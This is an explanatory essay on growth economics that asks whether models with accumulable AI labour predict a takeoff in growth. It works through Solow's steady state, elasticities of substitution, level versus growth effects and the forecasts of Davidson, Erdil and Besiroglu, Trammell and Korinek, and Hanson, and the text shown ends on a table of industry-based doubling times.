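# Whether growth models with increasing returns to AI labour can produce takeoff

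## The dispute and the terms it needs

A growth model is a set of equations for how an economy's output changes as its machines, workers and technology change. In the best-known one, published by the economist Robert Solow in 1956, an economy settles on a steady state, a path on which output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. The model takes the growth of population and technology as given, and an economy pushed off its path by a war or a windfall gradually returns to it. The workers in Solow's model are people, and a country cannot produce more of them by investing more. If AI systems could do the work of people, however, a country could get more of this AI labour by buying more chips and writing better software. Some growth models then predict a takeoff, a lasting rise in the growth rate to far above its present level.

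Researchers disagree about whether to believe those models. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argued that AI able to replace workers across the economy, including researchers, could push this above 30% a year, fast enough to double the world economy every two to three years. He called such growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against. They found that standard growth models generally predict growth of this order once AI can substitute for labour, and they put the odds of it happening this century at about even.

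Samuel Hammond answered them in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He accepts the 30% yardstick and expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he denies that the speed-up will last. He thinks the long run is neoclassical, meaning that models like Solow's describe it and the economy will settle into a steady state again. Hammond is willing to imagine AI workers that emulate people in every respect, so the dispute is largely about how such workers would affect the economy.

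### Inputs and returns

A production function gives output from the inputs that go into it. The usual one is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between zero and one. In a competitive economy it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put at about a third for developed countries.

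With α = 1/3, A = 1, 8 machines and 27 workers, output is 18, because the cube root of 8 is 2 and 27 to the power of two thirds is 9. Doubling the machines to 16 raises output to 22.7, doubling them again to 32 raises it to 28.6, and doubling them to 64 raises it to 36. Each doubling raises output by 26%, but the first 8 extra machines add an average of 0.58 units each, while the last 32 add only 0.23. This decline is called diminishing returns to capital. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates it with laptops. The first billion go to the workers who gain most from having one, but after ten billion, another billion hardly matters because there is nobody left to use them.

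Doubling both machines and workers, to 16 and 54, exactly doubles output to 36, because one could build a second copy of every workplace and staff it in the same way. The copies don't need a second set of ideas, since one factory's use of a design does not stop another from using it, a point that growth theorists take from Paul Romer. If technology doubles as well, output rises to 72, four times the original.

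So a great deal depends on which inputs an economy is able to double. Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital always qualifies. Its stock changes by

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

where s is the fraction of output that people invest and δ the fraction of the capital stock that wears out each year. Human labour qualified for most of history, when more output meant more food and more food meant more people. In the richer countries that link broke around 1880, as families began to have fewer children while their incomes rose. Higher output has since made people richer without making them more numerous.

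AI labour would restore the link, because investors could add workers as well as machines. In the small economy above, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26%, while doubling machines and workers together raises it by 100%. If the extra output also produces better technology, doubling all the accumulable inputs more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to accumulable inputs. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

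### How well one input replaces another

The formula includes an assumption about how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%.

Trammell and Korinek give examples with consumer goods. Food and other goods have an elasticity below one. Cheap clothes can't replace food, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory-made and handmade goods have an elasticity above one. As factory goods became plentiful, buyers switched to them so readily that the share of spending on them rose even as their prices fell. Inputs with an elasticity below one are called gross complements, and those with an elasticity above one are called gross substitutes. The production function above has an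 elasticity of exactly one.

The elasticity strongly affects output when one input grows and the other does not. Suppose machines and workers have equal weight in production, and one unit of each produces an output of 1. If the number of machines then rises a hundredfold, an elasticity of one half raises output to 1.98, and adding more machines can never bring it to 2. With an elasticity of one, output rises to 10. With an elasticity of two, it rises to about 30 and has no ceiling.

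Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. In a later version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek also take the current elasticity to be no higher than one. Their central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. Today's estimates cannot settle that, because they are based on machines that still need people.

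### Level effects and growth effects

Growth theorists distinguish a level effect, which raises the path of output once without changing its long-run growth rate, from a growth effect, which changes the rate. Suppose output is 100 and grows by 2% a year. An invention that raises output by 50% but leaves growth at 2% has a level effect. After fifty years, output is 404 instead of 269, still 50% higher. An invention that raises the growth rate from 2% to 3% has a growth effect. It adds far less output at first, but after about 42 years output is higher than it would be with the first invention, and the gap keeps widening.

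Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a level effect can still push annual growth above 30% while it lasts, if the one-time gain is large and arrives quickly enough. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 33% a year if it takes eight years, but 6% if it takes forty. One year of very fast growth is therefore weak evidence that the long-run rate has changed.

### Four outcomes

People discussing AI and growth often conflate four outcomes that are distinct in the models. To compare them, suppose world output is growing at 3% a year when AI begins to do the work of people.

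In a temporary burst, the growth rate jumps and then falls back, which produces a level effect. If growth is 30% for five years and 3% from then on, output ends up 3.2 times as high as it would have been with 3% growth throughout, and the ratio stays there.

A higher constant growth rate is a growth effect. If the rate rises from 3% to 10% and stays there, output doubles about every seven years instead of every twenty-three.

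Accelerating growth means that the percentage rate itself keeps rising without limit, though it is finite on every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I growth explosion. Their example is an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods, so that Y = A·K. Capital then grows at the rate s·A − δ, and output at

g + s·A − δ

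where g is the growth rate of technology. Put g at 2%, s at 20%, δ at 5%, and A at 0.3, which means that a dollar's worth of machines turns out thirty cents of goods a year. Growth begins at 3%. As A rises, the machines pay for new machines sooner and sooner, and growth passes 30% after about 85 years.

A finite-time singularity is a solution in which a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Aghion and colleagues call it a Type II explosion. It arises when technology grows at a rate that increases with its own level. For example, suppose technology, A, starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = 0.03·A², and output is proportional to A. Both grow at 3% a year at the start, 6% once A has doubled and 12% once it has doubled again. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many occur within about 33.3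 years, when A and output become infinite.

Annual growth of output along these four paths looks like this:

| Years since the start | Temporary burst | Higher constant rate | Accelerating growth | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 3% | 10% | 7.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 3% | 10% | 10.4% | none: output is infinite after 33.3 years |

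An observer in year 10 could not tell the economies in the last two columns apart, and both would be growing more slowly than the one with a constant 10% rate. The burst has the fastest growth of the four in year 3, but it is the only one that is not a takeoff, because its growth rate returns to its earlier level.

Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules out infinite output, but that it also rules out exponential growth forever, even at the ordinary 3%. They read all these solutions as paths that an economy might resemble for some time, until land, energy or some other limit that has not mattered much before begins to constrain growth. On that reading, an infinity in the equations shows that they leave something out, but it does not refute their predictions for the decades before it.

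In the Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond combines two of the outcomes, forecasting a temporary speed-up and then a steady state with a higher growth rate than today's. He also expects technology to add equal amounts to income per head over time, rather than equal percentages, which would let the percentage growth rate fall towards zero. These two expectations do not fit together well, and the second is much more pessimistic than Solow's model, in which technology keeps growing by a constant percentage.

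### Two meanings of "explosive"

"Explosive" causes more confusion than any other word in this literature. Davidson uses it to mean that world output grows by more than 30% a year, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* specifically requires output in some year to exceed 130% of its highest earlier level, which excludes recoveries from a crash. In their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, requiring growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade.

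Elsewhere, "explosive" describes the shape of the growth path. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which growth becomes explosive, by which they mean superexponential, with a growth rate that keeps increasing whatever its current size. Tom Davidson has thus used the word in both senses, five years apart. Erdil and Besiroglu also use the second sense when they describe, in their introduction, scenarios in which growth rates rise without bound.

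Whether a path in the table counts as explosive can depend on the sense of the term. A five-year burst at 30% meets the test of speed but does not accelerate in the long run, and it is too short for the debaters' test, which requires a decade. The accelerating economy takes 85 years to reach 30% growth. Constant growth of 10% is explosive in neither sense, though it would multiply output more than a hundredfold in fifty years. It is clearer to reserve "explosive growth" for world output rising by more than 30% a year and to call a percentage rate that rises without limit "accelerating growth".

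Published odds also need to be read with care, because they rest on different assumptions. In the 2023 debate, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% and Besiroglu put it at 65%, but both assumed that AI able to do most human tasks already exists. Davidson did not assume this when he gave at least 10% for this century, so his figure also accounts for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive in time. He and Clancy may therefore disagree more than it appears from their figures.

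Hammond defends the neoclassical long run partly by arguing that economies recover from transitory shocks. A transitory shock is a one-time gain or loss that leaves every parameter of the economy unchanged, such as a war that destroys a tenth of the machines. This leaves three questions. Can the Solow steady state be used to forecast an acceleration caused by AI, given that the Solow model takes the growth of technology from outside the model? What do the takeoff models change to get a different answer? Do the effects of transitory shocks still fade in those models?

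## What the Solow model predicts when AI raises productivity

Hammond forecasts that AI will speed up growth, which will then return to a steady rate. Growth in Solow's model follows a similar path after an improvement in technology. How strongly the model supports the forecast depends on what produces the model's steady state.

Solow built the model to replace an older one by the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, which treated the saving rate, the growth rate of the workforce and the amount of capital per unit of output as constants. Steady growth was then possible only if the three numbers happened to match. Otherwise an economy would spend long periods with rising unemployment or a worsening shortage of workers. Solow (1987), in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, remarked that an outsider who had read this work would have expected to find capitalism in ruins. The theory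 also implied that a country with spare workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate, which he found implausible. So Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, let the amount of capital per worker vary.

### Where the steady state comes from

It helps to write technology as something that multiplies labour:

Y = K^α·(B·L)^(1−α)

B is the efficiency of labour. This is the earlier production function rewritten with A = B^(1−α). If B doubles, each worker does the work that two did before, so B·L is the number of effective workers.

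The fraction of output invested, s, and the depreciation rate, δ, are constant. The number of workers grows at rate n and their efficiency at rate g.

The capital stock therefore grows at the rate s·Y/K − δ, while the number of effective workers grows at n + g. Capital per effective worker, k = K/(B·L), grows at the difference between the two rates. Since output per effective worker is k^α, this gives

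dk/dt = s·k^α − (n + g + δ)·k

The term s·k^α is investment per effective worker, and (n + g + δ)·k is the investment needed to keep k constant by replacing worn-out machines and equipping the additional effective workers.

Take α = 1/3, population growth of 1%, technology growth of 2% and depreciation of 5%. The economy then has to invest 8% of its capital stock each year to keep k constant. A saving rate of 32% is on the high side but gives round numbers:

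| Capital per effective worker | Output | Investment | Investment needed to keep k constant | Yearly change in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | +0.24 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.96 | 2.16 | −1.20 |

At k = 8, investment is just enough to keep k constant. An economy with less capital invests more than it needs to, so k rises towards 8. An economy with 27 units of capital has 27 times as much as an economy with one unit, but only three times the output and so three times the investment. That is too little to maintain its capital, so k falls towards 8. Diminishing returns to capital therefore make the steady state stable from both sides.

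Solow showed that this always happens with the production function used here. He also drew other functions for which capital per worker rises without limit. These cases matter once machines can produce output without human workers.

With k constant, capital and output both grow at n + g, here 3% a year, and output per worker grows at g, here 2%. If g stands for the growth rate of A instead of B, output grows at n + g/(1−α) in the long run. The 1956 article mistakenly prints this rate as n + αg/(1−α), which would mean that capital grows faster than output forever.

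The saving rate affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. It works through the ratio of capital to output, which settles at s/(n + g + δ), or 4 in the example. Suppose people permanently raise their saving rate from 32% to 40%. At first, capital grows by 5% a year instead of 3%, and output grows by about 3.7%. As the capital stock grows, maintaining it takes a larger share of investment, and growth gradually returns to 3%. Output ends up about 12% higher than it would have been. An investment boom in data centres would have the same effect in this model if the computers were ordinary capital that people use.

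### A one-time gain of 20%

Now suppose that AI tools raise the efficiency of labour by 20% in a single step, after which it goes on growing at 2% a year. The tools help people work and do not replace them. McQuinn and Whelan (2007), in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross-Country Growth Dynamics*, use a form of the production function that makes the effect easy to follow:

Y/L = B·(K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

With α = 1/3, output per worker equals the efficiency of labour times the square root of the capital-output ratio. That ratio returns to 4 in the long run, so a 20% rise in the efficiency of labour eventually puts output per worker 20% above its old path. Output initially rises by only 13% (a factor of 1.2 to the power of two thirds) because the capital stock has not yet changed.

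The other 7 percentage points arrive as firms invest part of the extra output. McQuinn and Whelan give the speed as

λ = (1 − α)(n + g + δ)

which is two thirds of 8%, or 5.3% of the remaining gap per year. To see why, imagine capital 1% below its steady path. The investment needed to keep k constant is then 1% lower than usual, but output, and with it actual investment, is only a third of 1% lower. The difference goes into closing the gap.

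This catching up adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year after the jump, raising it from 3% to 3.3%. The boost then shrinks, and half of the remaining gap is gone after 13 years. Output is 16% above its old path after ten years, 18% after twenty-five and 19.5% after fifty, when growth is again indistinguishable from 3%. Most of the gain comes from the jump itself, and the extra growth afterwards would be hard to notice among ordinary booms and recessions.

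### How fast economies converge in practice

Cross-country data offer a test of that speed, because a country below its own steady path should grow faster until it catches up. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, looked for this in up to 98 countries between 1960 and 1985. With the values they used, the textbook model implies that a country closes 4% of the gap a year and gets halfway in about 17 years. After allowing for differences in investment and population growth, they estimated much lower rates of 0.6% to 1.7% a year, depending on the group of countries. Allowing for schooling as well raised the range to 1.4–2.0%, and even at 2% a country takes 35 years to get halfway.

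The Solow model can explain why economies approach their steady state slowly if it includes human capital, the skills people acquire through education. An economy can invest in skills as it does in machines. If machines and skills each have an exponent of a third in the production function, diminishing returns to the two together set in more slowly, and the predicted speed of convergence drops to about 2% of the remaining gap per year.

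In this version of the AI example, output rises by only 6% at once, because both machines and skills have yet to adjust, but it still ends up 20% higher. The remaining gap closes at 2.7% a year instead of 5.3%, but it is twice as large, so the first-year boost to growth is again 0.3 percentage points. Because the gap closes more slowly, that boost takes 26 years to halve instead of 13.

McQuinn and Whelan dispute the low estimates. Mankiw, Romer and Weil had assumed that technology grows at the same rate everywhere. In McQuinn and Whelan's data for 96 countries, technology shrank by an average of 2.4% a year between 1960 and 2000 in the worst-performing tenth of countries and grew by 4.1% a year in the best tenth. A country that is rich because its technology is good, and not because it has more capital than it can maintain, has no reason to slow down. A statistical comparison that ignores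 this difference makes convergence look weaker than it is. Mankiw, Romer and Weil had themselves warned that lasting differences in the level of technology could bias the estimates in this direction.

McQuinn and Whelan avoided this problem by tracking the capital-output ratio, which can return to its steady value even if technology behaves differently across countries. Assuming 5% depreciation, they estimated that the ratio closes 6.3% of the gap to its steady value each year, slightly above the 5.6% that the model implies for their sample. Some of this agreement is probably built in, because they had to construct the capital stocks from past investment and an assumed depreciation rate. When they assumed 4% depreciation instead of 5%, the estimate fell to 5.6%.

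For AI forecasts, the dispute is about how long the adjustment lasts. On any of these estimates, a one-time 20% productivity gain adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth after the initial jump, so a takeoff would have to come from technology itself.

### A level effect that looks like a takeoff

The Solow model doesn't limit how large an improvement in technology can be. If AI raised output tenfold over a decade, growth would average 26% a year during that time and fall back afterwards. This would be a level effect, but people living through it could reasonably call it a takeoff.

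In the Solow model, output would lag behind such a change in technology because capital takes time to build. Suppose the efficiency of labour grows at a constant rate for ten years, reaching ten times the level it would otherwise have reached, and then returns to growing at 2%. Everything else, including the saving rate, stays as in the earlier example.

| Year | Growth of output | Output relative to its old path |
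|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 26% | 5.9 times |
| 11 | 8% | 6.2 times |
| 20 | 4.8% | 7.9 times |
| 30 | 3.9% | 8.8 times |
| 50 | 3.3% | 9.6 times |

After ten years the economy has obtained a sixfold gain but still has to build the capital for the rest. Its growth rate rises from 20% to 26% during the decade, even though technology improves at a constant pace, because capital growth climbs from 3% to nearly 18% a year as investment responds to higher output. An economist with data for only those ten years might well conclude that growth was accelerating without limit, but it falls to 8% in year 11.

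Erdil and Besiroglu use a level effect of this kind as one of their arguments for explosive growth. They meant it for the case in which AI leaves some tasks to people and fails to raise the long-run growth rate. Their example is an economy whose output depends on a large number of tasks, with workers and other inputs spread evenly over them. AI then makes most of the tasks almost free, and only a fraction f remains that it cannot do cheaply. All the existing inputs move to those remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/f times as much as before. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and σ is below one, output rises by a factor of

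(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

When f is 10% and σ is one half, output rises a hundredfold. Concentrating the inputs on the tenth of tasks that are not automated raises output by a factor of ten. Output rises by another factor of ten because the automated tasks are now abundant and no longer limit production.

The gain is very sensitive to both σ and the share of tasks not yet automated. If a quarter of the tasks remain and σ is one third, the gain is eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu use their range for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, 0.45 to 0.87, as a guide to σ. With a tenth of the tasks remaining, the gain is about 66-fold at the lower end of that range and nearly fifty million-fold at the upper end. The second figure is absurd and comes from treating the supply of AI work as infinite, which they acknowledge exaggerates the gain when tasks replace one another fairly easily.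 If AI could supply only nine times the human input on each task, even automating every task would raise output at most tenfold. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

The speed of the gain matters as much as its size. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over time keeps growth above 30% a year only if it takes less than about 18 years. Over 30 years it amounts to 17% a year, and over 40 years to 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible pace, at which steady growth would fall short of their own 30% threshold. They reason that AI able to do every job might need up to ten billion times as much computation to train as AI that first has a visible effect on the economy, and that better chips, better software and more spending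 would provide that increase within 40 years.

They answer that growth would be uneven, because the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable. Suppose that AI takes over 3% of all tasks each year for thirty years, until a tenth are left to people, with σ at one half. Output rises by 6% in the first year. In the last year, the share of tasks left to people falls from 13% to 10%, and output rises by 69%. Growth averages 17% a year but exceeds 30% in each of the last four years. If the same process takes forty years, growth exceeds 30% in each of the last three.

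This makes explosive growth compatible with slow automation, provided that AI automates most tasks and workers can move immediately to the remaining ones. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to build new capital, which in the Solow example limited a tenfold gain to sixfold after ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument less robust than their others and concede that the gain might take long enough to keep growth below 30% throughout. They are not quite consistent about how likely that is. They call a delay of 80 years implausible in the paper, but *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research institute where both worked, lists among the strongest objections the possibility that automation takes a century or more.

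### What "exogenous" means for a forecast

Given a path for technology and for the number of workers, the Solow model predicts how much output will rise and how long the adjustment will take. Both paths are exogenous, meaning they come from outside the model. As McQuinn and Whelan point out, anyone who wants to predict output per worker must first make an assumption about technology.

The Solow model has a steady state because it assumes that the productivity growth rate, g, is constant. If a forecaster assumes that g will rise by one percentage point every decade, output growth in the model rises without limit. Someone who expects takeoff and someone who doubts it could therefore use the same equations and differ only in the values they choose for g.

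This weakens the model's support for Hammond's argument. Growth in a Solow economy settles down after a speed-up only if technology goes back to growing at a constant rate, which is the point in dispute and needs evidence from outside the model. In the Foundation for American Innovation essay, he also argues that a more dramatic speed-up will be shorter because the economy reaches its new frontier sooner. That is true by arithmetic if the total gain is fixed, but it does not follow from the Solow model if the size of the gain is open. After a sudden improvement in technology, the capital-output ratio closes half of its gap in 13 years whether the improvement is 20% or tenfold, so a larger improvement brings faster growth for just as long.

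In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) objected to the idea that exogenous technological progress must be constant, erratic or mysterious. He expected progress to speed up or slow down from time to time, and thought that people might be able to explain such a change perfectly well afterwards, "only not as a systematic part of the model itself". Firms spend money on research in the hope of profit, and he said that it would be very odd if this spending had nothing to do with technological progress. He left the process that links them out of the model because he doubted that economists could say anything useful about it in an equation for the whole economy.

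A large rise in g because of AI would thus be consistent with Solow's model, though the model would not explain it. Within the model, a steady g over the past century is no reason to expect a steady g over the next one. Someone who expects g to stay near 2% may be right, but they are extrapolating from history.

By 1994 Solow saw the attempt to explain technology as the most promising part of newer growth theory, but he warned that an assumption can easily determine the answer. If each innovation raises productivity by a certain percentage, an economy that devotes more resources to research grows faster for as long as it does so. If each innovation adds a fixed amount, the same effort yields a one-time rise in productivity. He did not know which assumption was better and thought there were few usable facts to decide it. Part of the process might also be impossible to model, since fields of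 research open up and close down unpredictably. An AI system that doubled the number of innovations per year could therefore raise either the growth rate or only the level of productivity, depending on an assumption that the 1956 model does not contain.

A good forecast of what AI systems can do is not enough to predict the path of B, because B measures how productively people work, and useful knowledge can exist for a long time before it changes that. In a passage from 2000 that McQuinn and Whelan quote, Solow wrote that "abstract technological knowledge by itself butters no parsnips". He thought two countries would need similar skills, management habits, social norms and institutions to have the same technology in practice. A forecast of B therefore has to include how quickly firms will reorganise around AI as well as how quickly AI will improve.

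A deeper difficulty is that investment cannot add workers in Solow's model. In the basic version, the workforce grows at a constant rate whatever happens to output. Solow also tried a version in which higher wages draw more people into work, and found that the economy still settled into growth at the rate n. Both versions take the number of available people as given. He noted in a footnote that in his economy "capital cannot be used to produce labor". Data centres that run AI workers would be capital that produces labour. An economist can still represent these workers as a faster rise in L or B, but their number then does not respond to investment. The calculation therefore omits the possibility that a richer economy buys more AI labour and becomes richer still.

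## What changes when capital can do the work of labour

Solow's 1956 article already contains economies that never reach a steady state, although they have neither technical progress nor increasing returns. In one of the diagrams, Solow drew an economy in which every additional machine adds less than the one before, yet capital and output per worker grow "beyond all limits". His third worked example gives a formula for such an economy:

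Y = (a·√K + √L)²

Doubling both inputs still doubles output. Unlike in the usual production function, machines can produce without any workers, in which case output is a²·K. The elasticity of substitution is two, so machines and workers are gross substitutes.

Solow found that this economy has no steady state if s·a² is greater than n, the growth rate of the workforce. He measured output after the replacement of worn-out machines, so when depreciation is counted separately, as in the earlier examples, s·a² has to exceed n + δ. Suppose a² is 0.3, people save 25% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year and the workforce grows by 1% a year. Then s·a² is 7.5%, above the required 6%, and capital per worker rises forever.

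Growth slows as capital per worker rises. With 100 units of capital per worker, the capital stock grows by 5.5% a year and wages make up 15% of income. With 10,000 units, the capital stock grows by 2.8% a year and wages make up 2%. In the long run, capital and output grow by 2.5% a year, or 1.5% per worker. The economy no longer settles into the steady state of the previous section, but nothing resembling a takeoff occurs.

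The elasticity of substitution determines whether such an escape is possible. If it stays at one or below, output per machine falls towards zero as machines accumulate, and upkeep eventually absorbs all investment. If it stays above one, output per machine falls only to a floor, the amount a machine can produce without workers. In the earlier example of an economy that gives machines and workers equal weight, the floor is 0.25 when the elasticity is two and 0.5 when the two are perfect substitutes. With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, capital growth falls towards 1.25% a year in the first case and 7.5% in the second.

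Solow also noted that capital per worker cannot grow without limit if people stop saving once the return on capital is low enough. But in his third example the return never falls below a², so people would have to stop saving while their machines still earned 30% a year before depreciation.

### Machines that do everything

In the extreme case, machines can do every job. Trammell and Korinek model total output as output from machines plus output from people. As machines accumulate, the human part becomes negligible and output approaches Y = A·K. They interpret A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If A is constant, capital and output both grow at the rate s·A − δ from the opening comparison, which is not necessarily fast. The ratio of capital to output is 1/A, so the growth rate depends on how much capital a dollar of yearly output requires. The table assumes 5% depreciation.

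| Capital needed per dollar of yearly output | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if they save 50% | Growth if they save everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 28% |
| $2 | 7.5% | 20% | 45% |
| $1 | 20% | 45% | 95% |

Even an economy that had replaced all its workers with capital would grow barely faster than the world economy does now if its capital-output ratio were 3. Growth above 30% a year requires cheap, productive machines or a very high saving rate.

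The price of the machines that replace people therefore matters a lot. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms divide their capital between ordinary equipment and robots that do human work. If the exponent on equipment is a third, making robots eight times cheaper quadruples the output of each dollar of capital, and firms start to build robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace one worker. Because growth raises capital per worker, and wages with it, this would eventually happen even if robots never became cheaper. The argument gives little indication of when, and it assumes that a machine able to do all human work can be built at some finite price.

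### When technology improves as well

If A rises at a constant rate, growth accelerates, as in the opening comparison, but there is no finite-time singularity because each doubling of A takes the same time however rich the economy is. A singularity is possible when higher output also speeds up technical progress.

People might respond to higher growth by saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that this would not stop the acceleration under the usual assumptions about savers. In the standard model of saving, consumption grows at

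(return on capital − impatience)/η

where impatience is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how strongly they prefer an even level of consumption over time. With a return of 30%, impatience of 2% and η equal to 2, people choose to let their consumption grow by 14% a year. If the return rises without limit, so does the growth rate they choose, unless η itself rises without limit as they become richer.

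### A fixed input

Land and minerals are the obvious objection to unlimited growth through machines. Trammell and Korinek add an input in fixed supply, which they call land, and give it a constant share of income. If land receives 5%, machines account for the remaining 95% once they have replaced workers. In a steady state capital grows as fast as output, so

g(output) = g(technology) + 0.95·g(output)

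and output grows at the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 20%. When machines have a share of only a third, the same technology growth gives 1.5%. The fixed input thus turns accelerating growth into a constant rate, but a very high one.

This 20% is a long-run rate, and the economy may take a very long time to reach it. With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, 20% growth requires a capital-output ratio of 1. An economy that starts with a ratio of 3 grows by 4.2% a year at first. It reaches 8% after 55 years and 12% after 111, because diminishing returns are so weak that the ratio adjusts very slowly. An economy whose machines initially produce twice their own value each year would start at 44% growth and gradually slow. For the first several decades after automation, growth depends much more on the productivity of the machines than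 on the long-run formula.

Trammell and Korinek defend the 5% figure by noting that natural resources receive a smaller share of income than that today, and that the share is not rising noticeably. They add that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. But if resources are gross complements to machines, their share of income will rise as machines multiply, and resources will eventually slow growth to the rate at which people learn to use them better.

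The same formula follows from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which machines take over a growing share of tasks, but Aghion and colleagues object that this model fits the historical record badly. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so the model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen steadily. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues say that new tasks for people, or tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, might explain this. The record is a reason to doubt that growth rises smoothly with each automated task, but it does not show what would happen once machines could do all of them.

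### Trammell and Korinek's cases

Trammell and Korinek sort the possible outcomes by what machines can do and by whether some input stays fixed. For economies that automate production but leave research to people, with technology growing at a constant rate, their long-run results are:

| What machines can replace | Growth of output | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers everywhere, imperfectly | Accelerates | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
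| Workers everywhere, perfectly | Accelerates | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Workers who make machines, but not all who make consumer goods | Accelerates | May stay constant | Rise ever faster |
| Workers everywhere, imperfectly, with a fixed input | Higher constant rate | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Workers everywhere, perfectly, with a fixed input | Higher constant rate | Falls to zero | Fall towards zero |

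None of these cases has a finite-time singularity. Trammell and Korinek obtain singularities only when machines also do research and the feedback from output to technology is strong enough.

The third row describes an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, while consumer goods still need both. If machines have an exponent of a third in making consumer goods, a capital stock that doubles every year raises consumption by 26% a year. This result depends on an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of exactly one. With a lower elasticity, human labour would limit consumption however many machines there were.

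### Hanson's computers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson made an early estimate of the speed. He added computers, whose price halves every two years, to a Solow-type model. Some computers help people work. Others could replace people, but firms don't build them until they are cheap enough to compete with human wages.

He gave labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output, as if a fixed input accounted for the remaining 23%. He also assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Before machines replace workers, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

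Most of the jump comes from the falling price of computers. Once machines do the work, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves to computers, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27·p)/0.23

where p is the rate at which computer prices fall, about 35% a year in Hanson's example. If computer prices took ten years to halve, the same formula would give 12.5%. If they stopped falling, it would give 4.3%, no more than before machines replaced people. Hanson's model is therefore a forecast of what happens when labour becomes as cheap as computing and computing keeps getting cheaper at the pace of the late twentieth century.

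Two of Hanson's variations show how much the growth rate depends on the other inputs. If jobs that only people can do keep a share of 5%, output doubles every 27 months instead of 18. If all the exponents are a fifth higher, which leaves a much smaller role for fixed inputs, output doubles in less than six months. Hanson called his parameters conservative, but he also ignored depreciation and assumed that firms can produce and install machines instantly.

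### Estimates from industry data

Newer estimates replace the single number A with data on what each industry needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, estimates how quickly 398 American industries could expand if machines did all the work and firms reinvested everything. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what these industries buy from one another, and data on their buildings and equipment.

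Suppose a single industry uses 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output, which leaves 45 cents for expansion. If producing that dollar requires a capital stock of 75 cents, the stock can grow by 45/75, or 60% a year. For an economy with many industries, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest sustainable growth rate by finding the mix in which all industries grow at the same rate without running short of one another's products.

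The series then makes the assumptions less generous. It replaces workers with robots that cost $30,000 each and can work around the clock, so that one does the work of about four people, and with computers in data centres. It allows for poorer mines and costlier energy, for a month's delay in installing equipment and six months for buildings, and finally for consumption. The economy's doubling time in years changes as follows:

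| Assumptions, added one after another | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in installation and construction | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

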